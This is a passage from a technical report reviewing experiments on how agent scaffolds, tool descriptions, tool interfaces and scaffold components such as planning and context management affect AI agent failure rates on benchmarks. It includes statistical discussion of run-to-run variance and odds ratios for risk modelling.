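Some of these gaps would have appeared without any change of scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested three models in the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with one attempt at each of 15 tasks. GPT-4o scored 0.667 in one scaffold and 0.400 in another, a difference of four tasks. The researchers then repeated one combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the tool-calling scaffold, without changing anything. Its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because two tasks that had failed the first time succeeded. If the second run had used a different scaffold, the change would have looked like a 13-point improvement from the scaffold.

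A simple calculation shows how large such accidents can be. Suppose a share *f* of tasks changes outcome between two identical runs, and gains and losses are equally likely. If the tasks are independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √(*f*/*n*), where *n* is the number of tasks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured *f* by rerunning seven models on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found a median of 13%. The table applies that figure to three experiments with single attempts, but only as a rough guide, because *f* differs between benchmarks.

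| Experiment | Tasks | 95% range for two identical runs | Largest gap between scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, tau-bench | 15 | ±18 points | 27 points |
| Vats and Golev | 50 | ±10 points | 8 points |
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | 63 | ±9 points | 27 points |

The range applies to one comparison chosen in advance, whereas the last column gives the largest of many, so a gap slightly outside the range is weak evidence of a real difference. None of the tau-bench comparisons was significant on its own. ReAct came last with all three models, but if the four scaffolds were equally good, the same one would come last all three times about 1 time in 16. The 27-point drop for Claude on Terminal-Bench 4 is much harder to explain by chance.

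Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and compared every change of scaffold with a repeat of the same run. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median scaffold change altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same as a rerun, while changing the model altered 26%. They also tested four of the models on most of the remaining SWE-bench tasks, which gave them 445 usable tasks and allowed finer comparisons. The results ruled out a true difference of more than 5 percentage points in eight of the 12 scaffold comparisons.

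A single run could be misleading, even with 445 tasks. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the three scaffolds, its best and worst scores differed by at most 0.2 points. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

A limit of 5 points is less reassuring when failures are rare. On the 391 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 completed in all three scaffolds, it failed 4.9% in Claude Code and 6.9% in mini-SWE-agent. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 3.9 points. If the Claude Code rate is taken as exact, mini-SWE-agent could raise the odds of failure by 10% to nearly 90%. The difference was not significant after Liu and Han corrected for the number of comparisons. An experiment would need far more tasks to show whether a scaffold doubles the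 failure rate of an agent that fails once in a hundred tasks.

A new release of a scaffold also counts as a change of scaffold. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, found that five open-source coding scaffolds averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They tested 35 successive releases of one of them, Qwen Code, with the same model on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls.

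Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a difference of several points between any two releases. A steady improvement across all 35 releases would have been easier to detect, so the result is better evidence against steady progress than against occasional setbacks. Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced some declines to particular code changes, most often in the parts that manage the context or communicate with the model provider. The project's automated tests had caught none of the declines they documented. An analyst who rates a scaffold would therefore have to record its version and repeat the rating after updates.

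### Why the variance shares disagree

The 0.3% and 12% estimates differ mostly because they have different denominators. Dan and colleagues divided up the variance of individual attempts, each of which either succeeds or fails. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.7%, the scaffold for 0.3% and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.4%. None of these explained the other 65%. Wang and colleagues first averaged each run's scores over all the tasks in a category, which removes the differences between tasks and much of the luck in single attempts.

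The same scaffold effect can account for a small or large share of the variance in outcomes, depending on how many tasks are averaged. Suppose a model fails 4% of tasks in one scaffold and twice as many, 8%, in another. The overall failure rate is 6%, so the variance of a single outcome is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. Each scaffold's failure rate is 0.02 from the overall rate, so the scaffold contributes 0.02² = 0.0004, or 0.7% of the total. If an analyst instead averages over 642 independent tasks, the remaining variance shrinks by a factor of 642 and the scaffold's share rises to about 82%.

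The two studies look much more alike once the task and the unexplained variation are removed from the totals.

| Study | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues | 70% | 15% | 15% |

The choice of models matters too. Yao and colleagues published each pair's average score on the 274 tasks, so we can apply Wang and colleagues' formula to those scores, leaving out one model at a time. Each pair ran only once, so the last column also contains noise.

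| Models included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Nine, without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Eight, also without Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |

Removing Qwen cuts the last share by more than half, because much of that share came from Qwen's trouble with two scaffolds. Gemma scored well below the remaining eight models, so removing it too eliminates most of the variation between models. The scaffolds and tasks are the same in every row. The last row also supports the claim by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, discussed earlier, that scaffolds can matter more than models when the models have similar ability.

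In the medical study, the relative effect of scaffolds and models also depended on which models were included. Wang and colleagues divided the variance due to changing scaffolds by the variance due to changing models. For questions about long patient histories, this ratio was 0.64 with all five models and 1.45 with their three main ones. They contrast their results with the ratio of 7.8 that Zhang, Xu and colleagues obtained from three frontier models in three configurations of one scaffold.

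The shares of variance also depend on task difficulty. In Wang and colleagues' data-processing tasks, where agents rarely succeeded, differences between repeated runs accounted for 40% of the variance and the scaffold for about 10%. On the patient histories, which agents often got right, the scaffold accounted for 25% and repeated runs for 13%. When almost every attempt fails, scores differ little between scaffolds, even if one is much better.

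The scaffolds also differed much more in some of these experiments than in others. Dan and colleagues compared three coding scaffolds that all let the model run commands and inspect the results. Starace compared three ways of organizing the work, one of them with different tools. A scaffold may also do badly because researchers connected it poorly to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

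### Stronger models and better matches

Starace predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among the Claude models, the prediction held for the easier GAIA questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest model, had the largest. These figures exclude the runs that the software fault affected, but most of the comparisons still include the scaffold that had different tools.

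Yao and colleagues' results were closer to the original prediction. Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. However, these scores included partial credit. The average score of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied little between scaffolds, but the share of tasks it completed perfectly differed by 9 percentage points.

These findings are compatible if sensitivity to the scaffold depends on how difficult the task is for the model. Doubling the odds of failure raises a 50% failure rate to 67% but a 2% rate to only 3.9%. Li and colleagues' results follow this pattern. Claude Opus 5's score varied by 7 points across the four main scaffolds on a benchmark of general terminal work, where it scored about 60%, and by 27 points on the harder Terminal-Bench 4. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score varied by 11 points on the easier benchmark and by 6 on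 the harder one, where it failed at least 90% of the tasks in every scaffold. The scaffold probably matters less when a more capable model does today's routine work, but operators may then give that model harder work.

The best scaffold depends on the model. Liu and Han found that OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks and by less than 2 on the larger set.

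A developer's own scaffold isn't always the best choice for its model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two benchmarks but trailed OpenHands by 8 points on Terminal-Bench 4, and OpenAI's Codex was never the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra. Any benefit from developers tuning their models and scaffolds to each other doesn't reliably outweigh the other differences between scaffolds.

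Yao and colleagues also tested whether good matches between models and scaffolds carry over to new tasks. They chose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and then measured the results on another. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, this raised the share of perfectly completed tasks by about 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points but barely changed the average score. Much of the apparent benefit of matching scaffolds to models may therefore be due to luck or specific to the tasks.

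### Causes of the largest gaps

In several cases the researchers traced failures to specific rules in the scaffold. Li and colleagues found that OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was sending an edit command without the text to insert. Only one of the 55 runs earned any credit. In one matched case, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had designed its solution but before it had written any code. Pi and another scaffold, openJiuwen, let it continue, and the same design passed.

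Pi had the opposite problem. It sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs on two benchmarks ended with the agent waiting for a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra avoided most of these hangs by setting its own time limits, so the missing default was a hazard mainly for models that don't set their own.

The scaffolds also differed in what they did when a response reached the length limit. Pi ended the run, whereas openJiuwen asked the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them later earned some credit. Like Pi, OpenCode doesn't continue interrupted responses, and Liu and Han suspected that this caused its deficit with Qwen3.8-27B. Of the 34 runs that ended at the limit, 33 failed. However, when Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose only from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance.

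An analyst could check for all of these rules before deployment, which makes them better candidates for a risk model than a general rating of scaffold quality. But their effect would be hard to express as a fixed multiplier, because it depends on what the model does. A missing time limit, for example, does no harm unless the model runs a command that hangs. The added risk is roughly the probability that the model triggers the rule, multiplied by how much the rule then raises the probability of failure. The probability of triggering the rule has to be measured for each model.

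### Missing answers and wrong answers

Wang and colleagues found that scaffolds differ more in how often an agent answers than in how well it answers. This result comes from two kinds of task: choosing and computing clinical risk scores, and finding a fact in a long patient history. The table gives each model's range across five scaffolds. The scores cover only questions that the model answered in every scaffold, and a perfect score is 1.

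| Model | Risk scores: answered | Risk scores: score | Patient histories: answered | Patient histories: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 50–95% | 0.12–0.16 | 57–91% | 0.87–0.90 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46–100% | 0.10–0.16 | 81–100% | 0.82–0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80–98% | 0.13–0.17 | 59–100% | 0.56–0.85 |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B | 59–81% | 0.08–0.12 | 77–99% | 0.69–0.73 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 91–98% | 0.02–0.04 | 80–96% | 0.44–0.75 |

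The share of questions answered varied by as much as 54 percentage points, while the scores varied by no more than 0.06 in eight of the ten cases. The exceptions were GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7-Flash on the patient histories. The questions answered in every scaffold may have been easier than the rest. For Qwen on the risk scores, they made up only 39 of 96 attempts.

The value of getting more answers depends on how good they are. Most of Qwen's answers about patient histories were right, so a scaffold that produced more of them was more useful. Its answers on the risk scores earned an average of only 0.10 to 0.16, so a scaffold that always produced an answer mostly replaced missing results with wrong or incomplete ones. The benchmark gives both a missing answer and a completely wrong one zero, but a clinician notices a missing risk score immediately and may act on a wrong one.

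Many answers were missing because the agents ran out of time. In the ZeroClaw scaffold, Qwen reached the one-hour limit in 50 of its 96 attempts at the risk scores. Wang and colleagues recalculated the results with shorter limits. Averaged over the five models, the gap between scaffolds in the share of questions answered was 49 points after 15 minutes and 29 after an hour, while the gap in the benchmark score stayed at only 4 or 5 points. An operator who sets a shorter time limit could therefore change the mix of failures considerably without seeing much change in the score.

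Vats and Golev found that two scaffolds with the same success rates failed in different ways. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK each solved 50% of the tasks with one model and 46% with the other. Using a set of rules to sort the failures, the researchers classified 14 of OpenHands-SDK's 54 failures as wrong solutions that the agent had accepted as finished, compared with none of OpenCode's 53 or Goose's 60. Most OpenCode and Goose failures fell into a category that Vats and Golev interpret, at least for Goose, as the agent stopping when it was stuck.

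The pattern held for both models, which suggests that it came from the scaffolds. Some of the other differences reflect the test setup. OpenHands-SDK reached its 40-turn limit in 17 runs. The researchers' test system had no way to set a turn limit for OpenCode, so its long runs continued until they finished or ran out of time.

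## Experiments on the wording of tool descriptions

Researchers can rewrite a tool description without changing the model, the tool's code or the rest of the scaffold, whereas swapping a whole scaffold changes many things at once. The wording matters because the model has no access to the tool's code and must rely on the description to choose the tool and fill in its arguments.

### How a vague description leads to a bad call

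*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a tool that retrieves historical stock prices from Yahoo Finance.

| | Original description | Repaired description |
|---|---|---|
| How to set a date range | "Either use period parameter or use start and end" | Names two arguments, `start_date` and `end_date` |
| Date format | Not given | yyyy-mm-dd |
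| Call when a user asks about last March | A broad period covering several years | Only the dates needed |

The original description does not name the start and end arguments or specify the date format, so the model uses the period argument instead and retrieves far more data than the question requires. The answer may still be correct, but it costs more and takes longer.

In other cases the call itself is wrong. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong et al., 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks up the year a scientific work was published. For a question about Newton's law of universal gravitation, the model entered "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title, but no work has that title. When the description required a full title, the model entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*.

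Vague wording can also lead a model to choose the wrong tool. In *Verification-Guided Context Optimization for Tool Calling via Hierarchical LLMs-as-editors*, Li, You and colleagues (2025) describe a model that picks a hotel-booking tool when it needs the flight-booking one, because both descriptions use words like "reservation" and "confirmation". Their fix adds examples of requests that each tool should and should not handle.

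### Scoring 856 descriptions

Hasan and colleagues collected 856 tools from 103 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents discover and call tools. They divided a tool description into six components, based on Anthropic's guidance and 15 other sources. Three language models scored each component from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as a defect, or "smell" in software jargon.

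| Component | What a good description provides | Tools with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does and returns | 56.0% |
| Guidelines | When to use it and when not to | 89.3% |
| Limitations | What it cannot do or does not return | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | The meaning and effect of each input | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | Enough sentences to cover these points | 79.1% |
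| Examples | Examples that add to the explanation without replacing it | 77.9% |

Almost all of the tools (97.1%) had at least one defect. The entire description of PayPal's tool for creating invoices was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Companies' official servers scored no better than volunteers' servers.

The rubric is strict, and Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 3 is subjective. A one-sentence description loses points for length even if the tool is simple. For a risk analyst, a defect that 97% of tools share is normal rather than a warning sign, and the nominal failure rate of most agents already includes the effect of poor descriptions.

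### Effects on task success

To test whether repairs help, Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the tool descriptions, adding examples and limitations drawn from records of real calls. They then ran four models on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six domains. The odds ratio in the table compares the original descriptions with the repaired ones.

| Model | Failures, original | Failures, repaired | Odds ratio | Steps per task |
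|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.8% | 70.6% | 1.9 | 5.2 → 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 80.1% | 74.0% | 1.4 | 7.8 → 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3% | 74.8% | 1.0 | 7.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 84.4% | 78.8% | 1.5 | 9.5 → 7.0 |

The median gain in task success was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67.46%. The increase in steps is uncertain because, for the first three models, Hasan and colleagues took the results for the original descriptions from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the tests. Only Qwen3-Next ran with both versions under the same conditions, and its steps fell by about a quarter while its success rate rose significantly. Its repaired descriptions were also shorter, without parameter explanations or examples, because its context window was small. The extra steps in the other models could come from the longer descriptions or from differences between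 the two test setups.

Hasan and colleagues also report that the repairs made performance worse in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and domain (16.67%). These declines are weak evidence that good descriptions do harm. The published rates imply that three of them amounted to a single task each. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 solved five fewer web-search tasks, but the runs with repaired descriptions used a different search server from the original runs.

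The benefits were also concentrated in the finance tasks, which make up about a sixth of the benchmark but account for more than half of the net gain. All four models improved on these tasks, by 15 to 32.5 points.

### Why more text can hurt

Hasan and colleagues tested shorter versions of the repaired descriptions on five combinations of model and domain. GPT-4.1 solved 57.5% of the finance tasks with the full version and 67.5% with only the purpose and guidelines. It solved 47.5% with the purpose and limitations, and 40% with the purpose and parameter explanations, which was no more than with the original descriptions.

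The researchers explain the difference with the text for the stock-price tool. Its guidelines included a useful rule to set the end date one day later than expected, because the tool returns the previous day's closing price. Its limitations included the remark that "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability", which, unlike the rule, gives a model a reason for doubt but no instruction to follow. Longer descriptions also use up context, and parameter explanations may repeat the schema.

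Shorter tool descriptions did not always work better. On location tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 31% with the full descriptions and between 18% and 27% with the shorter ones. Across all five combinations, agents solved 57 of 192 tasks with the full descriptions and 61 with the best short version for each combination, chosen after the results were known. Shortening descriptions therefore saves tokens more reliably than it prevents failures.

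### Being selected and completing the task

In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare tool descriptions with the tools' code across 10,831 MCP servers. This method can reveal descriptions that are well written but false, which a rubric applied to the text alone would miss. They identified 18 kinds of defect, including 7,894 cases of repeated tool names and 3,449 in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning.

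The researchers then generated good and poor descriptions of the same tools, varying one quality at a time, and recorded how often GPT-4o mini selected each version. The test covered ten types of server and 1,000 requests.

| Quality varied | Selected with poor version | Selected with good version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: what the tool does and when to use it | 6.2% | 17.8% | 11.6 points |
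| Accuracy: agreement with the code | 7.1% | 15.9% | 8.8 points |
| Completeness: parameters, return values and side effects | 8.4% | 14.3% | 5.9 points |
| Conciseness | 9.1% | 10.6% | 1.5 points |

Functionality mattered most when the request was brief, such as "Read file," and completeness mattered more when it was detailed. The difference for conciseness is small enough to be due to chance, although Wang, Li and colleagues report it as significant.

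In a second experiment, the researchers took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote the description of one server in each group. The model selected the server with the new description 72% of the time. The researchers compared this with the 20% expected if all five were equally likely to be selected, not with how often the model had selected that server before the rewrite.

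The odds ratio between 72% and 20% is about 10, the same as SPAR-H's multiplier for a poor interface. But it would be a mistake to use it as a failure multiplier, because the five servers were equivalent and an agent that chose one of the other four might have completed the task just as well. The result is more useful to a developer competing for users than to an operator trying to prevent failures.

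To complete a task, an agent must also supply valid arguments, interpret the results and often repeat the process several times. An experiment with small models indicates how much of an improvement in tool selection can be lost in these steps. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) noticed that these models often call plausible tools that don't exist, and suspected that they were using names familiar from training. Their method has the model propose 32 names for a tool based on its description, then picks the name with the most close variants among the other proposals, measured by the number of characters that differ. It renamed Figlet, which turns text into ASCII lettering, to `ascii_converter`.

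With the new names, Llama 3.1 8B made 80% fewer errors of this kind on one tool-selection benchmark. On another, it chose the right tool in 68.6% of cases, up from 58.1%, but it also identified the right parameters in only 18.1%, up from 17.1%. On the retail tasks of tau-bench, which require whole conversations with a customer, it completed 11.1%, up from 9.7%, and its calls to nonexistent tools fell only from 115 to 98. The four small models' completion rates rose by 0.1 to 2.9 points, even though one of the models had gained 17 points at recognizing when no available tool was suitable. Lee and colleagues found that the benefits were generally smaller for larger models, which make this mistake less often.

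### Automatic rewriting

Rewriting hundreds of tool descriptions by hand is slow, so Guo and colleagues trained a small model to do it. The early training examples included records of successful and failed calls. Later examples increasingly left these out, so the model learned to work from just the old description and the schema. It can therefore rewrite the description of a tool that nobody has tried yet. For example, one tool had the description "Get Walk Score" and a format parameter whose explanation came from an unrelated movie service. The model added valid ranges for latitude and longitude and listed requests the tool was unsuitable for.

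With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the new descriptions raised success on multi-step requests from 33.5% to 44.6%, so the odds of failure were 1.6 times as high with the original descriptions. Success on single-step requests barely changed. Descriptions written by a general-purpose model following ordinary documentation guidelines reached 41.5% on the multi-step requests, so most of the improvement did not depend on the special training. These figures don't measure whether the user received a correct answer. A request counted as successful if the agent chose the right tool at every step and each call ran. After a mistake, the test supplied the correct tool's output before continuing.

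The effect varied widely between benchmarks. On requests to a movie database, success rose from 49.5% to 74.9%, an odds ratio of 3.0. On a function-calling benchmark where stronger models already did well, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 2.4 points. The benefits were largest when the list also included up to 150 added tools that were irrelevant or similar.

Guo and colleagues warn that their rewriting model may invent constraints, such as a range of values that the server doesn't enforce. An agent that followed such a constraint could reject a valid request, even though the new description would look better than the old one.

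*A Single Rewrite Suffices* (Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, suggests that elaborate methods for rewriting tool descriptions are often unnecessary. The study used a workplace chat assistant that routes each request to one or more of nine skills, such as email or people search. Engineers' hand-tuned descriptions scored 79.4% on F1, a measure that combines missed requests with wrongly routed ones and reaches 100% when there are neither. A single rewrite by a language model, given examples of routing errors, scored 79.2%, and up to ten rounds of revision did no better. In the one case the researchers timed, manual tuning took 120 minutes and the automated process took 3.8.

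A description generated from the skill's name alone scored 78.4%. Each test replaced only one of the nine descriptions and left the other eight hand-tuned, so this score may understate how much harm a full set of poor descriptions could do.

Zhou and colleagues found larger gains when the agent first had to search for candidates among about 16,000 tools. One rewrite improved the F1 score by about 4.5 points in that setting, compared with less than a point for fixed lists of 3 to 15 tools, where the score was already about 91%. Some of the original descriptions were little more than placeholders, which probably exaggerates the gain from rewriting them. No wording helped when the functions of two skills actually overlapped. For example, the assistant had a people search skill and another skill that both retrieved organizational information about people. Zhou and colleagues recommend changing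 what such skills do or adding explicit routing rules.

### Description quality as a risk factor

In the experiments that measured more than tool selection, poor descriptions multiplied the odds of failure by 1.0 to about 3, and usually by less than 2. That is enough to justify rewriting them, but well below the factor of ten that SPAR-H assigns to an ambiguous label. As with the leaderboards, these ratios come from agents that failed often (15% to 96% of the time with the original descriptions), and they may not hold where failures are rare.

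The effect is also inconsistent. Hasan and colleagues' repairs raised the median score of every component to nearly 5, yet the change in success ranged from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 32.5, depending on the model and domain. This may be partly because a description's quality depends on the other tools available. For example, "Finds information about people" is no longer clear enough when a second tool does something similar. When Zhou and colleagues' agent had to search the large catalog, descriptions tuned for a short fixed list improved F1 by only 0.4 to 1.0 points, compared with 3.7 to 4.5 for descriptions tuned for the catalog.

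The strongest argument for including description quality in a risk model is that an analyst can score descriptions before deployment, without running the agent. The three models that applied Hasan and colleagues' rubric agreed well on five of its six components, with intraclass correlations of 0.76 to 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement), and less well on the sixth, examples, at 0.62. But this agreement doesn't show that the scores predict failures, and Hasan and colleagues did not test whether the tools with the lowest scores caused the most failures.

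A short routing test may better predict which tools will benefit from rewriting. In Zhou and colleagues' large catalog, rewriting descriptions added 6.3 points for tools that had scored below 65% on an initial set of requests, and 0.6 for the rest. An analyst could use the rubric to find suspect descriptions, check them against the code, and test those tools with the full list the agent will have.

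## Experiments on tool interfaces and single scaffold components

Researchers have rewritten tool descriptions and varied other parts of the interface, such as how much each command does and what it returns. They have also switched planning and history management on and off while keeping the rest of the scaffold fixed.

### An interface designed for a model

Early coding agents mostly used software built for people, such as the Linux command line. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that language models are a new kind of user and need their own interfaces. A person can skim past irrelevant output, but every line a model receives takes up context and may distract it.

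The SWE-agent scaffold added a few simple commands to the command line. The file viewer showed 100 lines at a time. A search returned a short list of matches, or advice to narrow the query if there were more than 50. A single edit command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result, and a checker rejected edits that introduced syntax errors.

GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, when it used SWE-agent, and 11% when it used only the command line. Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the interface at a time.

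| Change to the interface | Tasks solved | Odds ratio of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 1 |
| No edit command | 10.3% | 1.9 |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% | 1.2 |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% | 1.6 |
| No search command | 15.7% | 1.2 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | 1.3 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | 1.5 |
| Old tool outputs kept in full | 15.0% | 1.2 |

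Agents did worse with a search command that showed results one at a time, as many editors designed for people do, than with no search command. They tended to step through every match until they ran out of budget or context.

Failed edits often led to more failed edits. An attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only 57.2% after one failure. The syntax check was meant to break this pattern, but its measured benefit was only 3 points, or nine tasks. If 13% of tasks change outcome between identical runs, as in Liu and Han's reruns of other coding tasks, two scores on 300 tasks can easily differ by 4 points through chance. Only three changes had an effect larger than 4 points: removing the edit command, showing search results one at a time, and displaying whole files.

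### How far single-tool scaffolds have caught up

Newer models need much less of this help. The project's later single-tool scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, has none of the special commands, and the SWE-bench team now uses it to compare models on equal terms.

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two scaffolds' published results on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent led by 9.6 percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (odds ratio 1.5) and by 4.1 points with Claude 4 Sonnet (odds ratio 1.2). They also ran ten models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode, which has many more tools, led mini-SWE-agent by 6 points with the weakest Qwen model and by 2.7 with the strongest. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the lead was only 0.6 points.

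Extra tools may still save money. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K3 had similar success rates in every scaffold but used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi.

Single-tool scaffolds still do worse on larger tasks. ProgramBench asks an agent to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent and 51.7 in OpenCode, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1 and 52.5. Hu and colleagues found that the larger scaffold mainly helped stronger models on these tasks, while weaker models did not benefit consistently. When the task was repairing issues, it mainly helped weaker models.

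### Edit formats

Coding agents usually edit files by find-and-replace. The model must quote the old text exactly and supply the new text, so a single wrong space makes the edit fail. Rewriting the whole file avoids this problem, but it uses far more tokens and makes mistakes more likely in long files.

*SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative to find-and-replace in which the main model describes the change in plain language and a cheaper model makes it in a fresh context. A second helper reads files and returns only the relevant parts. The table compares the two approaches.

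| Main model | Failed edits | Odds ratio | Unsolved tasks | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.6% → 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.1% → 28.0% | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 24.4% → 6.1% | 5.0 | 43.3% → 40.6% | 1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 18.0% → 5.2% | 4.0 | 41.2% → 37.1% | 1.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.4% → 4.1% | 6.0 | 36.7% → 35.1% | 1.1 |

Find-and-replace multiplied the odds of a failed edit by 2 to 6, but the odds of failing the whole task by only 1.1 to 1.2, probably because a failed edit returns an error and the agent can try again. The task results for the last three models come from two runs on 100 tasks each, so those differences could be due to chance, and the file-reading helper may have contributed to them. Failed edits are easy to count, but they are a poor substitute for counting failed tasks.

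### Switching off one component at a time

After comparing whole medical scaffolds, Wang and colleagues built MH-Lab, a small scaffold with one shared loop and three switches:

- Context management: the scaffold compacts older history as the context fills up. With the switch off, the history grows until it exceeds the input limit.
- Planning: the model maintains a plan, which the scaffold displays on every turn. The switch removes the plan, the tool for updating it and the related instructions.
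- Direct tool exposure: the context lists every tool with its parameters. With the switch off, the model has to search for a tool and then run it through a separate command.

Two models attempted the same 107 tasks, three times in each condition. The experiment capped the input at 65,536 tokens because summarization had occurred in only 2–5% of runs in the product scaffolds, which had larger windows. A component that activates in 2% of runs can change the outcome of at most 2% of them, so switching off summarization in those scaffolds would have revealed very little.

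The table gives the scores of the full scaffold and how much they change when one component is turned off. An asterisk marks changes whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Component off | Model | Risk scores | Patient histories | Data processing | Browser tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Context management | Qwen3.6-35B | +0.01 | −0.12* | −0.04 | −0.39* |
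| Planning | Qwen3.6-35B | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Direct tool exposure | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.00 | −0.14* | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| None | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Context management | GPT-OSS-120B | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.17* |
| Planning | GPT-OSS-120B | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.18* |
| Direct tool exposure | GPT-OSS-120B | −0.04* | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.15* |

All seven clear changes made performance worse. Context management mattered most in the browser tasks, which require long runs. Without it, Qwen exceeded the input limit in 67 of 72 runs, and its failure rate rose from 56% to 95%. The odds of failure rose about 15-fold, more than SPAR-H's factor of 10 for a poor interface. On data processing, the pass rate barely changed, but on the tasks with a reference list of correct items, the share of those items that Qwen found fell from 54% to 25%.

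Planning clearly affected the score only for GPT-OSS-120B in the browser tasks, where its median run fell from 176.5 turns to 63 without a plan. In Qwen's risk-score results, the average score fell by only 0.02 without a plan, but the number of runs without a valid answer rose from 24 to 47 out of 96. Removing the plan probably replaced many poor answers with missing ones.

### Tools that a model finds but cannot call

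Some scaffolds hide their tools behind a search function to save context. In MH-Lab, a model had to find a tool with `tool_search` and then run it through `tool_call`. Both models usually found the tool but then called it by its own name, as they would in most scaffolds, and MH-Lab rejected those calls. At least 98% of the rejected calls came after a successful search.

Qwen made at least one such call in 95 of its 96 risk-score runs, averaging 18 per run. It used three times as many tokens but scored the same, so making such a call did not necessarily mean that a run failed. On the patient histories, it made 43 rejected calls per run and its score fell by 0.14. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 64 rejected calls in the browser tasks and its score fell by 0.15, losing most of its original value.

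Wang and colleagues recommend making a tool directly callable once the model has found it, as Claude Code does. They also tested Hermes, a product scaffold with a similar search layer. Turning the layer off raised Qwen's success from 2 to 6 of 12 browser tasks. With the layer off, GPT-OSS-120B used the browser in all 24 runs, up from 3, but still completed none of the tasks.

Another experiment with product scaffolds shows that a safeguard can change the kinds of errors an agent makes. In ZeroClaw, a reminder to file a missing answer raised Qwen's score on the patient histories from 0.42 to 0.51, because Qwen had already found correct answers but had not filed them. In Hermes, GPT-OSS-120B filed four more answers after a similar reminder, all wrong.

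### The same switches in coding agents

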